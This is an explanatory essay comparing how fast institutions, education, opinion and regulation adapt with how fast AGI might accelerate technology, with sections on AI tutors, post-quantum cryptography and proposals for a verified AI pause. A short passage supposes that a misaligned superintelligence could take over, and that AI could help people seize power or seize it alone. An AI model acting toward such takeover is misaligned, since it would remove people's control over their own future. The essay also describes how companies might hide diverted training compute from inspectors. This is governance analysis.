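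After a star scientist died, papers in the star's field by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier work. The number of their papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars.

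The two groups of subfields followed similar paths before the deaths, and sudden and expected deaths had similar effects, so the deaths probably caused the change. But an 8.6% rise means most outsiders' work went ahead while the star was alive. The result may not hold in mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where they are huge. An AI researcher might be less shy of challenging a famous scientist, though other scientists would still decide whether to believe it.

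### Recovering from the loss of an industry

Workers and towns can also take decades to adjust to economic change. Imports from China surged after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the surge levelled off in 2010 but was still lowering employment and incomes in the most exposed American areas in 2019.

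Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers as well as areas. The table shows the estimated effect on an area of one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports, as a percentage of the area's working-age population in 2000.

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
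| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |

The number of jobs in these places recovered, but the population had grown too, so the share of adults in work was still about one percentage point lower in 2019. Most of the recovery came from people who were new to the workforce, especially immigrants and young people who had been children in 2000. Many of the new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. The former factory workers were less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another area, and more of them ended up in lower-paying industries.

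Losing a job can reduce a worker's earnings for decades. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American social security records to estimate the loss over the 20 years after a mass layoff. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous annual earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If AGI displaced many workers at once, their losses would probably be closer to the larger figure, or worse if few jobs remained for them.

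Institutions may affect how well people recover from losing a job. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, found that displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost three times as much in earnings as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of them found new work. Even the northern workers were still earning about 10% less five years later, according to *Long-term effects of losing a job are less severe in Northern Europe*, a summary from the Finnish research institute VATT.

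### When people change quickly

People can also change their habits within weeks. Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid workdays in 2019 and more than 60% in the spring of 2020. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022.

People already had most of what they needed for both remote work and chatbots. Office workers owned laptops and knew how to make video calls, and anyone with a browser could open a chatbot. Chatbot users could start alone, and lockdowns moved whole offices at once, so nobody had to persuade their colleagues first. Neither change required people to learn a profession, trust a stranger or give up a belief.

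Fast changes can also be shallow or temporary. Remote work surged in 2020 but later settled at a little over a quarter of working days. Schools moved lessons online within weeks that year, but learning suffered. American 13- and 14-year-olds scored 8 points lower in the national mathematics test in 2022 than in 2019, the largest fall that test had recorded.

### Cultural lag and social acceleration

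In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between changes in "material culture", such as machines and factories, and later changes in the customs and laws that should fit it. He argued that material culture usually changes first. Factories were injuring large numbers of workers by about 1870, for example, but most American states did not pass laws to compensate them until after 1910.

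Critics objected that Ogburn treated technology as the cause and society as the follower, when laws and beliefs also shape which machines people build. Ogburn later accepted that either could change first. Measuring a lag is a harder problem, because it ends when society has "adjusted", and people disagree about what a good adjustment would be. For example, someone who thought workers should bear the risk of their jobs would have seen no lag in 1900.

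The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration* (published in German in 2005) that technology, changes in jobs, families and habits, and the pace of daily life are all speeding up, and that each drives the next. People who feel short of time want faster technology, which changes society again. In Rosa's account, social change once took several generations, then happened from one generation to the next, and now happens within a single lifetime. He thinks democratic politics can't keep up, because deliberation takes as long as ever.

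The sociologist Judy Wajcman objects in *Pressed for Time* (2015) that people can feel rushed without having less time. Time-use surveys don't show a general loss of leisure, and working mothers are among those most affected by the pressure. The attitude surveys also count against the strongest version of Rosa's claim. Many opinions still change mainly between generations, so his account fits beliefs less well than it fits jobs and gadgets.

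### AI tutors

AI might shorten some of these processes, and the evidence is best for learning. Early results were discouraging. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted use of GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it.

More recent trials have had better results when teachers or software steered students away from copying answers. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built their own tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers planned lessons around the company's AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor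 that coaches pupils instead of giving answers. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam.

| Trial | Students | Length | Gain on tests without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at university | Full terms | 0.32 standard deviations |
| Google | 1,763 in lower secondary school | Eight weeks | 0.26 standard deviations |
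| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Two years | 0.06–0.08 standard deviations a year |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383, mostly aged 18 to 23 | One hour | 6 percentage points more than no tutoring |

A gain of 0.32 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, and the trial mainly covered applied science and mathematics courses. It also included too few classes to show which tools worked.

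Northcutt and colleagues found no meaningful difference between AI and human tutors overall, though they could not establish this for the verbal questions alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, compared with $75 for a human. The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the result is only weak evidence of what they remembered later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that a gain from AI had shrunk but not disappeared after a week.

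Getting pupils to use the tutor may be the harder part. In Tennessee, the tutor produced about the same gains as practice software without AI. The median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and often the message was just an answer. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built the AI into their lessons, 69% of pupils used it for the requested 12 hours or more. Pupils there who were already strong in mathematics gained the most, so better tutoring could widen gaps between pupils.

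None of these trials tested whether students could finish their education years earlier. An American surgeon typically spends four years at college, four at medical school and at least five training in a hospital. About six of those 13 years are mostly classroom study. If AI halved that part, training would still take ten years, because trainees need to treat real patients under supervision. That would be a speed-up of 1.3 times.

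Northcutt and colleagues suggest that human learning could have its own feedback loop, in which better teaching makes people better at using and developing teaching technology. They tested only the first step, whether AI helps people learn. Even if the loop worked, each round would take as long as people need to learn something, while every copy of a new AI model can have the same knowledge at once.

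### AI mediators and advisers

AI could also help groups to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Group members wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted a statement they might all accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

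Collecting opinions in writing removes one of the slowest parts of a discussion, because everyone can write at the same time instead of taking turns to speak. A thousand people could give their opinions in ten minutes instead of 83 hours. They would still need time to read the result and think about it, and they would not hear each other speak. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate.

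According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg also objected that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it was, when its designers had chosen how to rank statements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that researchers have tested such tools relatively little. The participants in the 2024 study also had little at stake. People negotiating over a pay cut or a border have reasons to hold out that a well-written statement doesn't remove.

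Conversations with AI can shift even firm beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that a short exchange with GPT-4 reduced Americans' confidence in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This suggests that some people with settled views have never had a patient, well-informed reply to them. But an AI with the same skill could also spread false beliefs.

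AI advice could save even more reading time. A 4,000-word summary of the 400,000-word report would take 17 minutes to read instead of 28 hours. The reader would then depend on the AI's judgement about what to leave out, and would need some way to tell whether that judgement was trustworthy.

### People at machine speed

These tools all leave the human brain running at its usual speed. The economist Robin Hanson explores a way round this in *The Age of Em* (2016). Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, creating an emulated mind, or "em", that would think and behave like the original. A faster computer would make the em think faster, and the company running it could copy a trained em as often as it liked.

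Hanson expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. At that speed, a year of experience takes less than nine hours, 13 years of schooling take under five days, and a 30-year generation passes in 11 days. Ems could debate a law for what felt like months within a single day. Hanson thinks their economy might double about every month, and that the era might last only a year or two in calendar time.

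Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't show everything that determines how the neurons behave. Philosophers also disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious, or would be the same person as the one whose brain was copied. Robin Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, which now looks unlikely, though AGI could speed up the research needed to make them.

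Even with emulation, most existing people would still think at ordinary human speed, at least at first. In the 100 seconds an ordinary reader spends on a page, a typical em would experience more than a day. Hanson expects ordinary people to live mostly on their investments while ems do nearly all the work. Any decision that needed ordinary people's informed consent would still have to wait for them to read about it and discuss it at their usual speed.

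## When technology changes faster than decisions can be made

AGI would speed up some processes far more than others. The table compares today's pace with the pace after AGI, using forecasts and worked examples from the earlier sections. "Measured" entries come from records, "modelled" entries from equations, and "guessed" entries from untested assumptions.

| Process | Today | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
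| AI software | Efficiency roughly triples each year (measured, but estimates vary widely) | About a 60% chance of over three years' AI progress in under one (modelled) |
| Computing power | A chip factory takes 4 to 5 years (measured) | About 3 years, if construction gets no faster (guessed) |
| Industry | World output doubles in about 19 years (measured) | First doubling in about 4 years, second in about 2 (modelled) |
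| Science | Technology improves by about 1.25% a year (measured) | Between 1.8 and 30 times as fast over a decade (modelled) |
| Adoption | Electric motors took about 40 years to supply half of factory power (measured) | Under 6 years for AI-run newcomers to win half a market (guessed) |
| Law | A US federal rule takes 1 to 4 years (measured) | 10 months instead of 30, if AI does all the drafting (guessed) |
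| Training a surgeon | 13 years (measured) | 10 years (guessed) |
| Ten-point shift in opinion as generations change | 15 years (modelled) | 15 years (modelled) |

Everything in the right-hand column is a forecast, because AGI doesn't exist yet. The science forecasts alone differ by a factor of more than 15. The forecasts in the last two rows are more reliable, because they depend mostly on how fast people learn and how long they live.

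Governments would get faster too, so whether they keep up depends on how far technology advances while they decide. If a rule takes 30 months to make today, two and a half years of progress happen in that time. If AI cut that time to ten months but technology moved ten times as fast, more than eight years of progress at today's pace would happen before the rule was finished. If technology moved only 1.8 times as fast, the figure would be a year and a half, and the government would be better placed than it is now. In this example, the government falls further behind only if technology speeds up more than threefold.

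### Uneven acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if every process in history had run faster by the same factor, the same events would have happened in the same order, only sooner. Speeding up only technology, however, has the same effect as slowing down everything else. They suggest imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its inventions, but with everybody awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

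They also imagine squeezing that century into ten years. People would walk on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

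The comparison exaggerates how much shorter a single crisis would be. Many of the deadlines in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis came from physical events, such as Soviet ships sailing towards Cuba and crews finishing the missile sites. AGI wouldn't make ships cross the Atlantic ten times faster, at least at first, so a similar crisis might leave leaders almost as much time as Kennedy had. They could have much less time to respond to attacks on computer networks, which can unfold as fast as the software runs.

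Kennedy also had no AI advisers, whereas leaders after AGI would have excellent ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advice to help a lot but think human brains and fixed political schedules would still slow decisions down. The 1962 crisis gives their view some support. Many of Kennedy's advisers first wanted to bomb the missile sites and took several days to come round to a naval blockade. An AI could have made the case for a blockade in minutes, but the advisers might still have taken days to accept it.

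The comparison works better for the number of decisions than for the time each one takes. Suppose a government faces one major decision a year and spends five months on it. If it faced ten a year, it would have about five weeks for each. Ten teams could prepare them in parallel, but the president would still have to understand all ten.

### Which decisions can wait

Leaders could postpone some of these decisions until they have better advice, and one argument is that they could postpone nearly all of them. If superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today. On this view, the only thing to work on now is making AI safe.

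MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that work on some problems can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, there's little point in hiring more chemists to search for drugs by hand. They also think preparing for nanotechnology can mostly wait, because the technology will probably arrive late.

The argument fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a politician or company boss might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country. Later, wiser AI couldn't undo this, because the people who had seized power would own it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power alone, since a takeover is easier with powerful human allies.

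Some choices are hard to reverse. Suppose a country gave every copy of an AI system a vote, out of concern for the rights of digital minds. If there were a million copies and the number doubled every month, AI voters would outnumber all the people on Earth in just over 13 months, and they could block any attempt to repeal the law. Treaties can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and say the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

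Leaders can sometimes gain time by agreeing not to act yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, so that people can work out the rules later with better help. This works only if the agreement comes before the first launch.

A temporary lead can turn into a permanent one. Russia grew about 50-fold in area between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still holds most of that land. The first company or country to reach the solar system's resources could gain far more without fighting anyone.

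Rivals have the most reason to agree to share while neither knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. Suppose a country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that the first fifth matters much more than the last. A guaranteed 20% is then worth 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.20. But once a country has won, giving up a fifth lowers the value of its share from 1 to 0.89, so it has no reason to share.

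Two overconfident rivals may never sign the deal. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each values racing at 0.80 and a guaranteed half at 0.71, so neither signs. It's also unclear what would make the winner keep its promise.

Some preparation has to start early because it takes years, such as negotiating a treaty, electing different leaders and teaching officials about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that procurement rules or privacy concerns may prevent officials from using the best AI at the critical moment, and that getting AI help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful.

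People know less when they decide early, though. The first draft of the EU AI Act, for example, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Early decisions are therefore safest when they keep options open, as a temporary ban on launching probes would, or when they prepare for a danger that is already clear.

### Replacing the world's encryption

The threat that quantum computers pose to encryption is a current example of a danger that people prepared for early. Browsers, banks and phones use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and check digital signatures. The older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is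 designed to resist both kinds of computer.

Moving to a new kind of cryptography has historically taken 10 to 20 years from publication of the standard to full use, according to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). Companies have to build the new algorithms into their products, and customers have to buy those products and fit them into existing systems. Many of the steps have to happen in order. For example, a bank's app can't switch until the software libraries and certificate systems it depends on have switched.

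Some equipment is even harder to change. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American military and intelligence systems, warned on 2 December 2026 about cryptography built into devices' hardware and basic software. Owners may have to replace these devices completely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

AI has now made the problem more urgent in two separate ways.

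On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the three new standards. Claude found the results, and AI models wrote computer-checkable proofs of them. The main result is a method for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. The computing power it needs grows fairly slowly as the problems get larger, but is still large at the sizes people actually use. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found the method would take more computing power than known attacks at those sizes. The panel added that improvements to the method could change this.

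Then, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies say these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's new standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before the public. They are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

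The December announcement is a reason to abandon the old encryption quickly, but the lattice papers raise doubts about depending entirely on the new kind. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to adopt them much faster. The panel of cryptographers recommends combining two algorithms based on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat both. Security specialists also want crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without redesigning everything around it.

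| Who | Target for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| New equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Most sensitive US federal systems | End of 2030 for agreeing keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| UK organisations | High-priority systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| Historical pace, counted from August 2024 | 2034 to 2044 |

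Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption several years later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US federal deadline was 2035 until an executive order brought it forward in June 2026. NIST says it will also retire the old algorithms sooner but hasn't given new dates.

A few companies can make a big difference when they control the software. The network company Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic it carries, according to Fakti's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*. Browser makers and large websites can update their software over the internet, but nobody can update a chip that wasn't designed to change. AI agents could help find old algorithms in a company's systems and rewrite the code. They would help less with equipment that has to be replaced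 by hand, or with steps that depend on other organisations. For example, a digital driving licence with a new type of signature is of little use until the people checking it can read the signature.

Data that has to stay secret for a long time is already at risk, because spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If a hospital takes eight years to replace its encryption and its records must stay secret for 20, the old encryption has to hold for 28 years.

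This is good evidence that AI can find a weakness in months that takes years to remove. But it's a mild case, because nobody has announced a practical attack and the replacement standards already existed. NIST began looking for them in 2016 because of concerns about quantum computers. If NIST had waited until AI found the weaknesses, the standards would still be years away.

### Proposals to slow AI down

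In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Governments could try to act faster, and could also try to slow AI down to give themselves more time.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, sets out conditions for a slowdown. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need rules for when a pause starts and ends and who oversees it, as Dawn reports. Anthropic didn't offer to stop alone, arguing that one company could do so immediately but would achieve much less, mainly changing who was in the lead.

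Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that the proposal had few details. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the proposal came a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, which made some observers suspect hype. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects this accusation.

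These suspicions are a reason to check the company's claims, but they don't show whether a verified pause would work. More relevantly, in February Anthropic dropped a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors carried on "wouldn't actually help anyone". That is consistent with what the company said in June, and it shows how easily competition can undo one company's promise.

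Amodei then called for slower AI development on 12 September. He also asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work needn't wait for an exemption.

On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

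Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers end up with worse products or higher prices. Similar public statements by companies are usually weak evidence of such an agreement. But the pause that Anthropic described would require competitors to agree to stop work, so they would probably need a government to order or approve it. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

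Britain's proposal focuses more on control of AI than on its speed. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that people must always stay in control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

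Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in the same year. If countries signed the compact as a treaty in December 2027 and it took as long to come into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would take effect in March 2032. A political declaration could apply at once, but countries could ignore it more easily.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

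Anthropic mentioned agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty in 1987, six years after talks began. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had let the other inspect its sites. The treaty shows that rivals can verify an agreement, but it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

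AI would be harder to inspect. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and the same chips have many other uses, according to the essay quoted in Quartz (2026). Satellite images can reveal a gigawatt data centre, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a new model.

Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents that serve its customers and secretly moves a tenth of them to training. Those 100,000 chips could perform up to about 8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly 80 times the training compute above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips are being used for, through monitoring built into the hardware or access to the company's records. Companies would worry about giving away secrets, and governments would worry even more about inspections of military computers.

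A pause also has to cover the right activities. If it stopped only large training runs for a year, and companies kept buying chips and improving their methods at today's rates, they would end the year with 2.5 times as many chips and software three times as efficient. They could then train models with 7.5 times as much effective computing power, and progress that would have been spread over the year might arrive all at once. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, which would shrink the jump, and governments could spread it out by lifting the pause in stages. Stopping the experiments that companies use to improve their methods would prevent more of the build-up, but small experiments are much easier to hide than large training runs.

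Competition tempts companies to cheat on an agreement to pause. If a company with a six-month lead stops for a year and its rival doesn't, it ends up six months behind. The temptation grows as AI speeds up, because six months of progress would be worth more. That is another reason to negotiate before a takeoff starts.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei had written before his September call that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, is also sceptical, describing Anthropic's plan as an extremely complex kind of arms control.

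A slowdown can be useful without binding every country. If the leading companies are a year ahead of everyone else, they could spend several months of that year on safety and still be ahead. How long they could slow down depends on the size of their lead, which outsiders can only estimate, and all of them would have to slow down together.

### The case against slowing down

A pause could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about six million more deaths. That is roughly 0.07% of the world's population, so on this measure a one-year pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points. A reduction of a full point would easily justify the pause, but the pause would not be justified if companies wasted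 the time.

The calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for a pause, and AI's other benefits, which would weaken it. A pause would also cause fewer deaths if medical researchers could keep using existing models.

Dean Ball, who opposes a ban on using AI in AI research, adds in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the same abilities can be both dangerous and useful. AI that is good at designing chemicals might also produce better materials. AI that finds flaws in software or cryptography only uncovers existing ones, which large states may already know about. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point in their December statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

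This argument is strongest when defenders can fix the flaws AI finds, as they can with encryption if they have enough time. It's weaker for something like an engineered disease, which isn't a danger until somebody designs it. Discoveries can also leak, and a flaw that one intelligence agency knows about is less dangerous than one that thousands of criminals can use.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Replacing old encryption, for example, protects people no matter who finds the weakness, and no country has to trust its rivals or inspect their computers. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer from any cyberattack, whether or not AI was involved.

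Building resilience takes time, though, and a slowdown could provide it. The most sensitive US federal systems have about four years left to adopt new methods of agreeing cryptographic keys. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, those four years would bring 40 years' worth of progress. At half that speed, they would bring 20. Resilience would also help less against a group that used AI to seize power, because the group would control the courts, police and armed forces that should have stopped it.
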